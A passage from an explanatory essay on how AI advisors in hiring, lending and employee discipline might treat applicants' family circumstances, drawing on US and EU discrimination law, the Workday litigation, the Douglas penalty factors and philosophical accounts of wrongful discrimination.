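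*Phillips v. Martin Marietta* is closer to the dispatcher's case. The company refused to accept applications from women with preschool children but hired men with children that age. The trial court saw no bias against women, because women made up 75 to 80% of those hired for the job. The Supreme Court held that an employer may not have one hiring policy for mothers of young children and another for fathers.

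However, it sent the case back in a short opinion so that the company could try to show that family obligations mattered more to a woman's job performance than to a man's. Justice Marshall objected in a separate opinion. He thought an employer could require all parents to arrange childcare that kept their work from suffering, but could not presume that mothers would fail to do so.

Title VII doesn't list parenthood as a protected characteristic, so *Phillips* wouldn't apply if the freight company rejected all parents of infants, although the company might face a disparate-impact claim. Some states do protect workers' family responsibilities, as Illinois has since 2025.

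Attendance records would not make a policy aimed at mothers lawful. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer made women pay nearly 15% more than men into its pension fund because women on average live longer. The Supreme Court accepted that the generalization was true but ruled the practice unlawful, because the statute protects individuals and many women do not outlive the average man. The freight company may ask all its applicants whether they can work one weekend in four, which is what it needs to know.

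### Questions about health, pregnancy and caregiving

The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to ask about disabilities before making a job offer, but they may ask whether an applicant can perform particular tasks. After a conditional offer, they may require a medical examination if they require it of everyone entering the same kind of job. The Act also forbids employers to reject someone because a relative has a disability.

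A second statute, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, treats family medical history as genetic information, which employers generally may not request or use against anyone. If an applicant mentions that her father has died, an AI advisor that asks about the cause, even out of sympathy, could therefore create legal trouble. How an employer should weigh a relative's illness in a disciplinary case is a separate problem.

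Pregnancy discrimination has counted as sex discrimination under Title VII since 1978. The statute does not expressly ban asking an applicant whether she is pregnant, but the EEOC has discouraged the question because it becomes evidence of discrimination if the employer then rejects her.

The EEOC also issued guidance on workers with caregiving responsibilities in 2007 and added to it in 2022. Federal law does not protect caregivers as such, but the guidance explains when treating them badly amounts to discrimination based on sex or on a relative's disability. It also covers decisions based on well-meant assumptions, such as passing over a mother for a demanding job because the employer assumes she would rather be at home. Courts may find the guidance persuasive but need not follow it, and the commission can withdraw it by a vote, so anyone relying on it should check its current status. *Phillips*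 and the statutes apply even if the guidance is withdrawn.

### Illinois's zip-code rule and the Workday case

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. The law covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and employers must tell people when they use AI for these purposes. Illinois employers must therefore avoid discriminatory effects from their AI advisors even if federal agencies stop enforcing an effects test.

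The wording doesn't seem to rule out every use of an address. The freight company could presumably use one to check whether an applicant can get to a 5 a.m. shift. Rating applicants by neighborhood would be much harder to defend, and an advisor might still do it after the zip code was deleted, since a résumé contains other clues to where someone lives. An older rule in Regulation B, § 1002.6(b)(4), bars a specific proxy. A lender may consider whether an applicant has a telephone at home, but not whether it is listed in her name, presumably because couples often listed the phone in the husband's name.

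A Connecticut law that took effect on October 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

The most important American case on AI in hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that employers rejected him for more than 100 jobs he applied for through Workday's software. Workday sells the software and does not do the hiring, but in 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. Mobley could continue with disparate-impact claims based on race, disability and age, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

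In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she saw the critical issue as whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on those applicants. She thought common evidence could settle this, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the software's recommendations.

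Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination statute does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive reported, but Judge Lin rejected it. She also ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face nationwide claims under California law, because the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged that it took part in the misconduct from its California headquarters (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). In the latest ruling, which Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists under July 6, 2026, the court refused to let Workday appeal the age question immediately.

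On November 10, Workday asked the court to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject broader classes that could include millions of applicants. Workday argues that it made none of the decisions in dispute, that two different companies built the three features at issue, and that each customer switches them on and configures them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing on the collective is scheduled for March 9, 2027, according to Mills.

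No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Under the rulings so far, a vendor can be sued over the effects of its recommendations even though its customers make the final choice.

### European limits on data

EU law puts tighter limits on the information lenders can use in credit decisions. Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which applies from November 20, 2026, requires lenders to assess whether a consumer can repay, using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may collect only what is necessary and proportionate to the loan. They may not use the special categories of data that EU privacy law protects, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, or take information from social networks. When a lender uses automated processing, the consumer can ask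 for a human to explain and review the assessment.

If the credit union's borrower asks it to, an American lender may consider his daughter's surgery. A French lender therefore appears to be in a different position: it seems barred from using the medical details, although it could consider that he had a large unexpected expense in the spring and no longer has it. An AI advisor for European lenders needs to separate the medical details from the expense, which is awkward when one sentence in the letter contains both.

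The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are used to recruit or select workers, decide on promotion or dismissal, or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers will have to manage risks, examine their training data for bias and design the systems for human oversight. Organizations that use the systems will have to keep logs and assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Existing discrimination and privacy law applies in the meantime.

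### A formal account of legitimate features

Laws like these list the facts a lender must leave out but give no general test for the rest. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) proposes one based on UK law, which is stricter than US law in some respects. A person claiming direct discrimination in the UK does not have to prove intent, and the courts treat an exact proxy, such as pregnancy for female sex, as the protected characteristic itself.

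Let *y* be the outcome that a decision-maker wants to predict, such as default, and let *x* be the features, meaning the facts in the file. Sargeant and Magnusson assume that some true process gives each person *i* a probability of that outcome, p(y | x_true), where x_true contains the features that really matter. Nobody observes this process. A lender estimates it with a model, p̂(y | x), which makes an error for each person:

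ε_i = p̂(y_i | x_i) − p(y_i | x_i,true)

They divide features into three groups. A legitimate feature, x_l, is part of the true process that produces the outcome. A non-legitimate feature is outside that process and would add nothing to the prediction if the modeler had the true features. Their example is hair length, which correlates with gender but has no causal explanation linking it to repayment. A protected feature, x_p, is one that discrimination law restricts even if it predicts the outcome. These groups correspond roughly to admissible, irrelevant and excluded considerations.

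Their test, conditional estimation parity, requires that

E[ε | x_p, x_l] = E[ε | x_l]

Among people with the same legitimate features, the model's average error should not depend on the protected group. Suppose men and women with the same income and debts all have a 10% chance of default. A model that predicts 10% for the men and 14% for the women fails this test, because it overstates the women's risk by four percentage points. If the women's true risk were 14%, the same predictions would pass. Passing the test would not make it lawful to treat the women worse, since UK law forbids direct discrimination even when the difference between groups is real.

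Sargeant and Magnusson apply this to a Finnish case in which a bank refused a man credit for online purchases. The bank scored applicants by how common bad credit records were among people of the same gender, age, first language and place of residence, and it did not ask about his income. He would have received the credit had he been a woman. The tribunal accepted that assessing creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but held that the bank had to assess his own finances and credit behavior. It rejected the use of place of residence because the bank had no evidence that data about an area showed anything about one resident's ability to repay.

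Their treatment of gender in this case is less convincing. They exclude it from the true process because the law prohibits its use, but the prohibition doesn't affect whether gender predicts default. It is clearer to say that gender may be relevant and that the law prohibits using it.

The paper uses zip codes to show that a feature can be legitimate in one decision but not in another. An insurer pricing flood cover for a house has good reason to use the zip code because it reflects terrain and past flooding. In university admissions, the paper argues, an applicant's zip code has no bearing on merit and is probably a proxy for race or social class.

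This contrast doesn't quite follow from their definition. An insurer that knew the elevation and flood history of every house would learn nothing more from the zip code, so under that definition the zip code is not a legitimate feature in insurance either. The two uses differ in what the zip code stands in for, and someone has to judge whether that belongs in the decision. In lending, it could stand in for local unemployment and race at the same time. For such cases, Sargeant and Magnusson suggest checking whether another feature predicts the outcome equally well and correlates less with the protected characteristic.

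## Deciding what to exclude when the law is silent

Discrimination law doesn't fully settle the dispatcher's case. In most states, no statute plainly forbids a freight company from rejecting all parents of infants, fathers as well as mothers. If attendance records give the company a business reason to do so, anyone who thinks it should still ignore whether an applicant has a baby needs a moral argument. Philosophers have offered several such arguments but disagree about the harder versions of the case.

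### Valid reasons that nobody should act on

In *Discrimination*, the legal philosopher John Gardner distinguishes disadvantaging someone for no valid reason from disadvantaging them for a valid reason that the decision-maker ought to exclude. He illustrates the difference with a series of imaginary employers.

One employer rejects a woman because, he says, women care more about their families than their jobs. Even if a lack of interest in the job is a reason not to hire someone, he has no evidence that this woman lacks interest. Gardner calls this rudimentarily bad discrimination. On his view, people justify what they did by the reasons they acted on, so the employer can't justify the rejection by finding out later that she was also less qualified than her rivals. An AI advisor makes the same mistake if it rejects an applicant because of her baby and then cites a real gap in her experience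 as the justification.

A more careful employer has learned from official statistics that the young women in his pool of applicants are more likely than the young men to take a long break within three years to look after children, which would be expensive and disruptive. He gives this very little weight, but when a woman and a man are equally excellent in every other way, it is enough to decide between them, and he hires the man. Gardner finds no error in how this employer reasons about risk, which he compares to avoiding badly lit streets because muggings are more common there.

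Gardner objects to what happens when many people reason like this. Relatives and friends treat looking after small children as the mother's job, so mothers take more time off work. That gives employers a real reason to avoid hiring young women or to give them less important work. A mother's husband can then argue that she should be the one to give up her job because it is less important than his. No employer can break this cycle alone, and even one who rejects the stereotype has a reason to keep the cycle going.

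Gardner proposes giving all employers a duty not to count the trait, however much it would otherwise weigh. Legislators and the public have to create that duty, through law or social custom, and decide which traits it covers, whether it protects men as well as women, and who has to obey it. Gardner treats these as questions of policy, to which the answer is "whatever works best in the circumstances".

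Gardner holds that discrimination is wrongful only where law or society recognizes it as wrongful, with a possible exception for acts that express racism. This has an uncomfortable consequence in one of Gardner's own examples, where an unprejudiced bus driver in 1950s Alabama sends a Black passenger to the back because a fight is about to break out. Many people would say that the driver wronged his passenger even if neither law nor society in Alabama recognized it.

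If Gardner is right, a gap in the statutes doesn't settle the dispatcher's case, because custom can create the duty too. Many American employers already tell interviewers to stay off the subject of children. Where no such custom exists, Gardner's argument only supports starting one, and a single freight company would achieve little by doing so alone. But a vendor whose AI advisor ranks applicants for thousands of employers could change the overall pattern through its policy on babies.

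### What is wrong with counting a relevant fact

Gardner explains how a duty can exclude a valid reason, but someone still has to choose which reasons to exclude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, the political philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, especially to people who are already badly off. Many small acts add up to that harm. He would exclude a fact if people would be worse off when decision-makers acted on it, counting the losses of the worst off most heavily. Researchers could at least try to measure this, for example by estimating how much longer new mothers would be out of work if every employer used attendance figures, and comparing that with the cost of the missed shifts.

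The encyclopedia describes a hard case for this view. A man fires a woman because he dislikes women, but convincingly blames her performance. Nobody ever learns the truth, she finds a better-paid job, and the position of women in general doesn't change. He still seems to have wronged her. Lippert-Rasmussen can reply that the man has a bad character but did nothing impermissible, which few people will find satisfying. The philosopher Richard Arneson suggests that people should follow a rule against discrimination even when breaking it would be harmless, because following it consistently does more good than judging case by case. His suggestion suits an AI advisor, which handles thousands of files and cannot tell which rejected applicants will soon find something better.

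Another response to the harmless firing is that the man disrespected the woman. Eidelson (2015), in *Discrimination and Disrespect*, bases his account on this idea and divides respect for a person into two parts, equality and autonomy. Equality requires a decision-maker to learn a person's interests and give them the same weight as anyone else's. Autonomy requires treating the person as someone who shapes her own life.

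People often express the second requirement as a duty to treat others as individuals. *Treating People as Individuals* (Eidelson 2013) points out that this can't mean we must never generalize. An employer who prefers experienced dispatchers is generalizing about experience. A later article, *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, says that treating someone as an individual means "taking due account of the information conveyed by her self-defining choices". The dispatcher's file records several such choices. She has spent six years in the trade, and she applied for a job with weekend shifts when her baby was three months old. An advisor that predicted her attendance from the baby alone would ignore these choices.

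The careful employer is a hard case for Eidelson. He read the woman's record, gave her full credit for it, and used the statistics only to choose between two equal candidates. It isn't obvious what he failed to take into account, yet employers like him keep Gardner's cycle going.

Eidelson's account also depends on how the decision-maker deliberates. Some philosophers, notably T. M. Scanlon, deny that an act's permissibility depends on the agent's state of mind. Language models make this problem worse, because it's unclear whether they deliberate in the relevant sense. An auditor would have to check instead whether the applicant's own choices affect the recommendation.

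Deborah Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) avoids this difficulty because its account doesn't depend on the decision-maker's state of mind. Suppose a school principal tells Black students to sit on one side of the hall and white students on the other. Nobody gets a worse seat, but the order is wrong in a way that seating students by surname wouldn't be. Hellman argues that it demeans the Black students. To demean people is to express that they deserve less concern and respect than others, while having power over them. Her test is whether drawing a particular line between people demeans any of them, given their society and its history.

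Employers have power over applicants, and many once dismissed women for marrying or having children. Refusing to hire mothers is therefore demeaning in a way that refusing to hire people who live far away is not. A rule against hiring any parent is less clearly demeaning, because parents as a group have never had low standing.

Hellman's test is hardest to apply, at least for AI advisors, when nobody sees the penalty. If a model takes two points off a mother's score within its calculations, it's hard to say what the deduction expresses, or to whom. Hellman could answer that the meaning of an act depends on its social context and doesn't require an audience, but people could argue about the meaning of an unseen number without settling it. Gardner raises a different objection, that discrimination is usually demeaning because it is wrong, rather than the reverse. If he is right, we need to know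 whether it is wrong before we can apply Hellman's test.

In *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, Moreau argues that marking people as inferior is only part of the problem. She discusses a Colorado baker who refused, on religious grounds, to make a wedding cake for two men, Craig and Mullins. Another shop gave them one free, but they still felt the baker had wronged them. Moreau's explanation is that his refusal forced them to think about their sexuality, and about what other people made of it, while they were trying to buy a cake.

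She calls what they lost deliberative freedom. People have it when they can make decisions about their lives without having to treat certain traits, or other people's assumptions about those traits, as costs, and without constantly having the traits in mind. Lippert-Rasmussen pointed out that a trait is a cost in this sense only if it makes some options harder to pursue than others. Moreau replies that a trait can also be a burden when it affects every option equally. For example, women athletes may earn less than men in whatever sport they choose, so their sex doesn't steer them toward one sport over another, but they still can't forget about it.

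Nobody has a right to complete deliberative freedom. Moreau imagines a Muslim woman who tries to raise money online for a pilgrimage and gets few donations. She bears a burden because of her religion, but nobody has wronged her. But if her employer makes her work during prayer times, she has to choose between her job and her religion, and Moreau thinks this arguably fails to respect her as someone capable of running her own life. On this account, an advisor should ask whether the burden comes from the person's own choices or from other people's assumptions. It should also consider how pervasive the burden is, how important the affected choice is to the person, and whether most other people face a similar burden.

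Parenthood is a hard case for this test because it resembles both of Moreau's examples. Having a baby is often a choice, and most people accept that parents will bear many of the burdens. But for many parents nothing matters more than their children, and an employer who makes them choose between child and job seems to be doing what the Muslim woman's employer did. *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, a discussion of Moreau's book, objects that many restrictions on deliberative freedom aren't even slightly wrong. Moreau can agree, but then whether a restriction is wrong depends on what respect for autonomy requires. She acknowledges that this may look like explaining one vague idea with another.

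### May a doctor prefer the patient with children?

These accounts mainly address facts that count against people. The baby could also count in the dispatcher's favor, since she supports someone besides herself. Medical ethicists have debated a similar problem for decades.

In the early 1960s a dialysis center in Seattle had far more patients than machines, and patients it turned down could expect to die. A committee of mostly laypeople decided who would get treatment, and it considered how many dependents each patient had.

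The philosopher Frances Kamm discussed choices like this in the first volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1993). Suppose a doctor can either save one patient's life, or save another's and also cure a third person's sore throat. Adding up the benefits favors the second option. Kamm thinks the sore throat should make no difference, because each of the two patients has their life at stake, and it would be wrong to deny the first an equal chance of survival for such a small benefit to someone else. She calls this the principle of irrelevant utilities.

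When everything else is equal, even a very small weight on the sore throat would decide the doctor's choice, so the doctor has to exclude it. Gardner's careful employer faces the same problem.

Losing a parent is a much larger loss than a sore throat, though, and Kamm left room for larger losses to count. Anyone who wants the doctor to ignore a patient's children needs another argument. Dan Brock's *Separate Spheres and Indirect Benefits* (2003) distinguishes two restrictions that might supply one. The first, known as separate spheres, is to count only health benefits when distributing health care. It is close to Walzer's view that each kind of good has its own principle of distribution. The second is to count only direct benefits, meaning those to the patient treated.

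The two restrictions can give different results. A nurse who will treat other patients provides an indirect benefit, but it is a health benefit. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many countries vaccinated health workers early, partly for this reason. A patient who can return to a well-paid job gets a direct benefit, but the salary isn't a health benefit. The benefit to children of keeping their parent is indirect and mostly unrelated to health, so either restriction would exclude it.

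One argument for excluding the children is that they don't need the treatment themselves. Kamm distinguishes people who need the scarce resource from people who would gain only if somebody else got it. A second, Kantian argument is that a doctor who chooses the more useful patient treats the other patient's life as less important because it is useful to fewer people. A third is that using children to break ties is unfair, because a childless patient would lose every tie against a parent, and some patients are childless because they are infertile or their children have died.

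In a 2016 article, Jessica du Toit and Joseph Millum rejected four arguments against counting indirect benefits and concluded that doctors and health planners should evaluate direct and indirect benefits in the same way. This view is appealing because a child who loses a parent suffers a serious loss and did nothing to deserve having a doctor ignore it. Health effects are also hard to separate from other effects, since bereaved children may become ill.

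The fairness argument is stronger than the other two because it doesn't require denying that the children's loss matters. It assumes that patients with equal need have an equal claim to treatment. That seems right for a doctor choosing between two patients. It's less convincing for a health ministry deciding which diseases to study, because no identified patient is passed over for another, and a disease that mostly kills parents of young children may deserve extra research funding.

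### Whether exclusionary reasons exist

All this assumes that a valid reason can stop counting without being outweighed by a stronger one, which Moore denies. He distinguishes three things an exclusionary reason might do: forbid us to be motivated by a fact, remove the fact's bearing on what is right, or require us to stop thinking about it.

Moore thinks morality is seldom concerned with motives. People who keep their promises for selfish reasons have still kept them. He accepts that many people believe in the second kind of exclusion but thinks they are mistaken, because a valid reason always counts for something. A duty may outweigh so many other reasons that they seem to have vanished, but they are still there. In a comparison Raz suggested to him, someone standing in front of a dam sees no water until it spills over the top, although every drop behind the wall helps raise the level.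 Moore thinks the third kind of exclusion exists, but only as a practical precaution for people who might otherwise reopen a decision and get it wrong.

However, he includes sex discrimination among a few exceptions in a footnote. A legislature may give veterans preference for state jobs even though this disadvantages women, he writes, but it may not do so in order to disadvantage them. So even a leading critic of exclusionary reasons allows that motives can matter in discrimination. But this narrow exception would cover a manager who wanted to keep mothers out, not Gardner's careful employer, who has nothing against mothers and is only trying to avoid an expense.

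In *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, Himma (2024) grants that the concept of an exclusionary reason is coherent but argues that we never need it. Raz's soldier can treat the order to take the van as a very weighty ordinary reason, which only something exceptional could outweigh. That fits American military law, which doesn't require soldiers to obey every order. Raz's tired investor has ordinary reasons not to consider a complicated offer late at night. Himma also imagines someone who could earn a trillion dollars by torturing a person for ten seconds. The moral reason against torture outweighs the money, so we don't need a second kind of reason to exclude the money from consideration. In his view, exclusionary reasons add a step to deliberation without any benefit.

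Applied to hiring, Himma's approach would mean that the unfairness of rejecting the dispatcher because of her baby outweighs the company's interest in attendance. This works even when she is tied with a rival, since the unfairness is serious and the careful employer's reason is very weak. But it's hard to describe that unfairness without mentioning reasons. The company would do nothing wrong by hiring the rival, and the dispatcher would have no complaint if he had won a coin toss. But the company shouldn't hire him because she has a baby. The unfairness is therefore a reason against acting for a certain reason, which is how Raz defined an exclusionary reason.

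Adams gives up Raz's focus on motives and defends exclusion by arguing that valid reasons really can stop counting toward a particular choice. Moore had objected in an earlier article that we don't have that sort of sovereignty over morality. Adams replies that we do, within limits, because morality leaves many things for people and institutions to settle. Roles are one example. A teacher's fondness for a student is a reason to be kind to her, but not to raise her grade by even one point, however fond the teacher becomes. Organizations also use rules and roles to settle which goods they will pursue, since they can't pursue them all at once. If everyone who held a role decided afresh what to consider, the organization couldn't coordinate anything.

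An excluded reason still counts in other choices. It can even decide the choice it was excluded from if it matters more than playing the role at all, as when a soldier refuses to commit an atrocity.

Adams shows convincingly that roles can exclude reasons, but not which exclusions are right. A company could define its recruiter's role to exclude every sign of hardship or disability, including the ones that ought to count. Adams's account also depends on how we describe the choice. A company choosing a dispatcher can treat the baby as excluded, but the baby seems to count again if the company describes the choice as one of "a dispatcher without competing commitments". Adams concedes that picking the right description takes judgment. An organization still needs something like Moreau's or Hellman's test to decide what its roles should exclude.

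The dispute matters less to someone building an AI advisor than to philosophers. Moore and Himma could both accept a flat rule against taking babies into account, because a model might weigh them badly. The main disagreement is about when to break the rule. Himma would allow it whenever the opposing reasons were strong enough, while Adams would require those reasons to be more important than making a fair selection at all. Either way, a human should make that decision, because the rule wouldn't really constrain a model that was allowed to suspend it whenever a case seemed exceptional.

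### The dispatcher's baby, test by test

The baby could affect the recommendation in at least three ways. The advisor might mark the dispatcher down on the unsupported assumption that mothers are unreliable. It might use sound attendance figures for parents of both sexes to break a tie with a rival against her. Or it might break the tie in her favor because the baby needs her wages. The table applies each account to these three possibilities. Some of the verdicts are inferences, since none of these philosophers discusses the dispatcher.

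| Account | Against her, on a hunch | Against her, on sound figures | For her, because the baby needs her wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner | Wrong, because there is no valid reason | Wrong if law or custom excludes it | Depends on whether the duty also protects people without children |
| Lippert-Rasmussen | Wrong if it adds to the harm that mothers suffer | Probably wrong if many employers do it | May be right if new parents are badly off |
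| Eidelson | Wrong, because it ignores her record and choices | Hard to fault if she gets full credit for them | Wrong, because it gives her interests more weight than her rival's |
| Hellman | Wrong, because it demeans mothers | Less clearly wrong, because it applies to all parents | Probably acceptable |
| Moreau | Wrong, because she pays for other people's assumptions | Probably wrong, because the choice affected is so important | Unclear, because being childless becomes a cost |
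| Separate spheres | Wrong, because a hunch says nothing about her work | Acceptable, because attendance is part of the job | Wrong, because the baby's needs are not |

Nearly all these accounts condemn the hunch, although Lippert-Rasmussen's would do so only if it caused some harm. They disagree about the attendance figures. The separate-spheres approach, which considers only whether a fact belongs to the kind of decision being made, allows them. Eidelson's account may too, and Gardner's could give different answers in different states or industries. To satisfy every account, a company would have to exclude the figures and accept an occasional missed shift.

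If the dispatcher writes that she can't work weekends because of the baby, the advisor may still count the fact that she can't work weekends. Moreau would probably also ask the company whether it needs every dispatcher to work one weekend in four, since the Muslim employee in her example complained about a work schedule.

The accounts divide differently over favoring the dispatcher for the baby's sake. Lippert-Rasmussen's concern for the badly off might support it, and Hellman's test probably permits it, since preferring a parent doesn't demean people without children. Eidelson's demand for equal weight counts against it, as does the fairness argument about childless patients. A practical objection, independent of these theories, is that the advisor knows about the baby only because the dispatcher mentioned it. Her rival may have three children and have followed the usual advice to leave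 them out of a cover letter.

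## Deciding when hardship counts in discipline

Hiring and lending decisions are mostly predictions, but discipline responds to something an employee has already done. The manager has to decide how serious it was and how much the employee is to blame, which depends partly on the employee's circumstances at the time.

In the timesheet case, the father's illness can affect the penalty but not the finding that the employee claimed 31 hours she hadn't worked. An AI advisor that calls this a "timesheet discrepancy" out of sympathy has made a mistake before it considers what the company should do.

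### Explaining the conduct, harming others, moving the reader

A fact about someone's family can explain what she did, show how the penalty would affect other people, or simply move the reader. The same fact can do all three, and the arguments for and against weighing it are different for each use.

The argument for weighing an explanation is that we judge people partly by the pressure they were under. We blame someone less for leaving work to nurse a dying parent than for leaving to play golf, even if both record the hours as worked. But the explanation has to account for the misconduct itself. Caring for her father explains why the employee was away, but not why she later wrote that she had been at work. She would be less to blame if she was exhausted and filled in her usual hours without thinking, or if her manager had refused her leave and she was afraid to ask again. If she knew she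 could take leave but wanted to be paid, her father's illness excuses much less. Federal law entitles many employees to up to 12 weeks' unpaid leave to care for a seriously ill parent, so the company should find out whether she knew about it and whether anyone turned her down.

An explanation can also count against an employee. If her father had another year to live, the pressure that led her to make the false entries would continue, and the company would have more reason to expect her to do it again.

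Suppose the employee also has two children who live on her wages. They don't affect how much she is to blame, but they could still matter, because they did nothing wrong and the company can foresee that dismissing her will hurt them. The main objection is that counting them would be unfair to a childless colleague who falsifies the same number of hours and loses his job, much as it would be unfair for a doctor to prefer patients with children. Nearly every dismissal also hurts somebody's family, so an advisor that gave a lot of weight to this harm would seldom recommend dismissal.

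An employee who claimed false hours could describe her father's last morning in a letter that makes her manager cry but tells him nothing more about the false entries. Weighing that description would reward good writing, including writing by a language model. But emotion can make a busy manager notice a fact he would otherwise have skimmed past. To check whether the writing is influencing its recommendation, an AI advisor can restate the letter in one flat sentence, such as "she was caring for her dying father during the hours she claimed", and see whether the recommendation changes.

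### The colleague who says nothing

A second employee might have the same record, the same 31 hours and the same dying father, but say only "I did it, and I'll pay it back" when his manager asks. He may be private, or he may think mentioning his father would sound like an excuse. An advisor that works only from the file will recommend a harsher penalty for him than for the woman who wrote a letter, although they are equally to blame.

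The company can treat them alike by asking every employee facing discipline whether anything was going on at the time that it should know about. This is better than ignoring hardship altogether, which would punish both of them more than they deserve. Some people will feel pressed to reveal private matters, and a few will make something up. The company can limit both problems by asking for dates and, where much depends on the answer, some confirmation. It doesn't need to know what the father died of, and the genetic information statute makes it risky to ask.

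Federal criminal courts have a more thorough system. Before most sentencings, a probation officer prepares a report that covers the defendant's family and personal history, so the judge doesn't depend entirely on what the defendant chooses to mention.

### The Douglas factors

US federal agencies have used a standard list for choosing penalties since 1981. In *Douglas v. Veterans Administration*, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against serious discipline, set out twelve factors. Most of them concern the offense, the employee's job and the agency's treatment of other people. Three admit personal circumstances:

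- Factor 4 is the employee's past work record, including length of service.
- Factor 10 is the potential for rehabilitation.
- Factor 11 is mitigating circumstances surrounding the offense, such as mental impairment, unusual tensions at work or provocation by others.

None of the twelve factors mentions family. A parent's illness can count under factor 11 if it helps explain the misconduct. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Determining the Appropriate Penalty for Federal Employees Charged With Misconduct* (2026) refers to mitigating circumstances "causally connected to the conduct". The illness can also count under factor 10 if the pressure is over and the employee is unlikely to repeat the misconduct. The loss of income to an employee's children has no obvious place on the list, although the Board never treated the list as complete.

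A commenter on that rule named a common mistake that each of the twelve factors guards against. Under factor 4, some managers treat long service as a reason for harsher treatment, presumably because an experienced employee should have known better. Under factor 10, some treat an employee's denial of the charge as proof that she can't be rehabilitated. The Board agreed that officials may not do this. An AI advisor could make the same mistake indirectly. If it gives a large reward for confessing, an employee who denies a charge and turns out to be wrong is penalized much more harshly for having defended herself.

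### Why the Board stopped requiring the list

The 2026 rule took effect on October 5, and appeals already pending on that date stay under the old framework, according to FEDmanager's *MSPB Finalizes Rule Overhauling Federal Employee Discipline Appeals*. Under the new rule, nobody has to address a particular set of factors. The Board considers the totality of the circumstances and decides whether the penalty is "within the tolerable limits of reasonableness", while giving substantial deference to the agency's choice. If the penalty is too harsh, the Board may reduce it only to the harshest penalty that would have been reasonable. The rule doesn't cover senior executives.

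The Board mainly complained that a list meant as a guide had become a compulsory form. Agencies filled in worksheets to protect themselves, and the two sides then argued over whether the manager had discussed every factor at sufficient length. This distracted them from the statutory question of whether the discipline promotes "the efficiency of the service". FEDmanager's *Trump Administration Proposes Major Overhaul of Federal Employee Discipline Rules* quotes Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, calling the resulting losses "foot-fault" decisions against managers.

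Supporters of the rule submitted two arbitration awards as evidence. In one, from 2018, an arbitrator reviewed the removal of a Forest Service employee who had been drinking when he accepted a fire assignment and drove a government vehicle to the fire. The arbitrator found the charges proven but reduced the removal to a 25-day suspension because the deciding official had not conscientiously evaluated each factor. The award illustrates the problem the Board describes.

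The other award, from December 2024, is a weaker example. The arbitrator upheld charges of timesheet falsification and lack of candor against an employee who had claimed overtime without doing the assigned work. The arbitrator then reduced the removal to a 30-day suspension, on the grounds that other employees had received lighter penalties in comparable cases and that discipline should normally increase in steps. Those are substantive reasons, and the Board accepts that comparable cases still matter.

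Opponents doubted there was much of a problem to solve. Raymond Limon, a former Democratic appointee to the Board, told Defense One in *Trump wants to scrap a key framework for federal-employee discipline* that any agency using the factors as a checklist had a poor policy or had misunderstood the law. He thought the proposal treated *Douglas* as the disease when "it may simply be the stethoscope". Agencies were already winning more than 80% of their cases before the Board. One commenter used the Board's annual reports to show that it reduced penalties in about 6.4% of the cases it decided in 1986, but in about 2% or less in the years sampled since 2000.

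The Merit Systems Protection Board replied that these figures measure the wrong thing, since it was concerned about the burden of arguing over the list and the cases that managers never brought. It relied mainly on its own experience and gave no count of how often this happened. Its joint proposal with the Office of Personnel Management before the rule, *Promoting Employee Accountability* (2026), cited older surveys in which supervisors complained about how long it took to deal with poor performers. A commenter pointed out that those studies recommended better training and did not support dropping the factors.

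Other opponents worried about what managers would overlook. One wrote that "a standard that requires nothing in particular protects nothing in particular". Several argued that the list was most useful before the decision, because it prompted officials to look for mitigating facts. The Board answered that agencies still have to prove that a penalty is reasonable and address important mitigating evidence. That protects an employee whose evidence is in the record more than the one who only said he would pay the money back.

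### Family ties in federal sentencing

The *Douglas* list set out what officials should consider, but the federal sentencing guidelines also used to list factors that judges should ignore or count only rarely. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Compilation of Deleted Departure Provisions* (2025) reproduces the old rules on departures, which were sentences outside the guidelines' recommended range. Judges could never depart because of a defendant's disadvantaged upbringing. Family ties were "not ordinarily relevant", so they could justify a departure only if they were present to an exceptional degree.

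If a defendant asked for a shorter sentence because his family would lose his care or income, the judge had to find four things:

- The sentence would cause a substantial, direct and specific loss of essential care or support.
- The loss would be substantially greater than what families ordinarily suffer when someone goes to prison.
- No program could reasonably make up for it.
- The departure would effectively address the loss.

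The test is a sensible compromise about harm to other people, and an employer could adapt it. Losing a parent's wages is the ordinary result of a dismissal, so it would not count, but losing health insurance halfway through a child's cancer treatment might. The company could then dismiss the employee but continue the insurance for some months. Under the old guidelines, too, family responsibilities that a defendant had actually met could affect the size of a fine even when they didn't affect the prison term.

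The guidelines also allowed a judge to give credit for accepting responsibility only under a separate provision, which sets a limited reduction. The judge could not use it again as a ground for departure. An advisor could easily count remorse twice, once for the employee's admission and again for her letter expressing shame.

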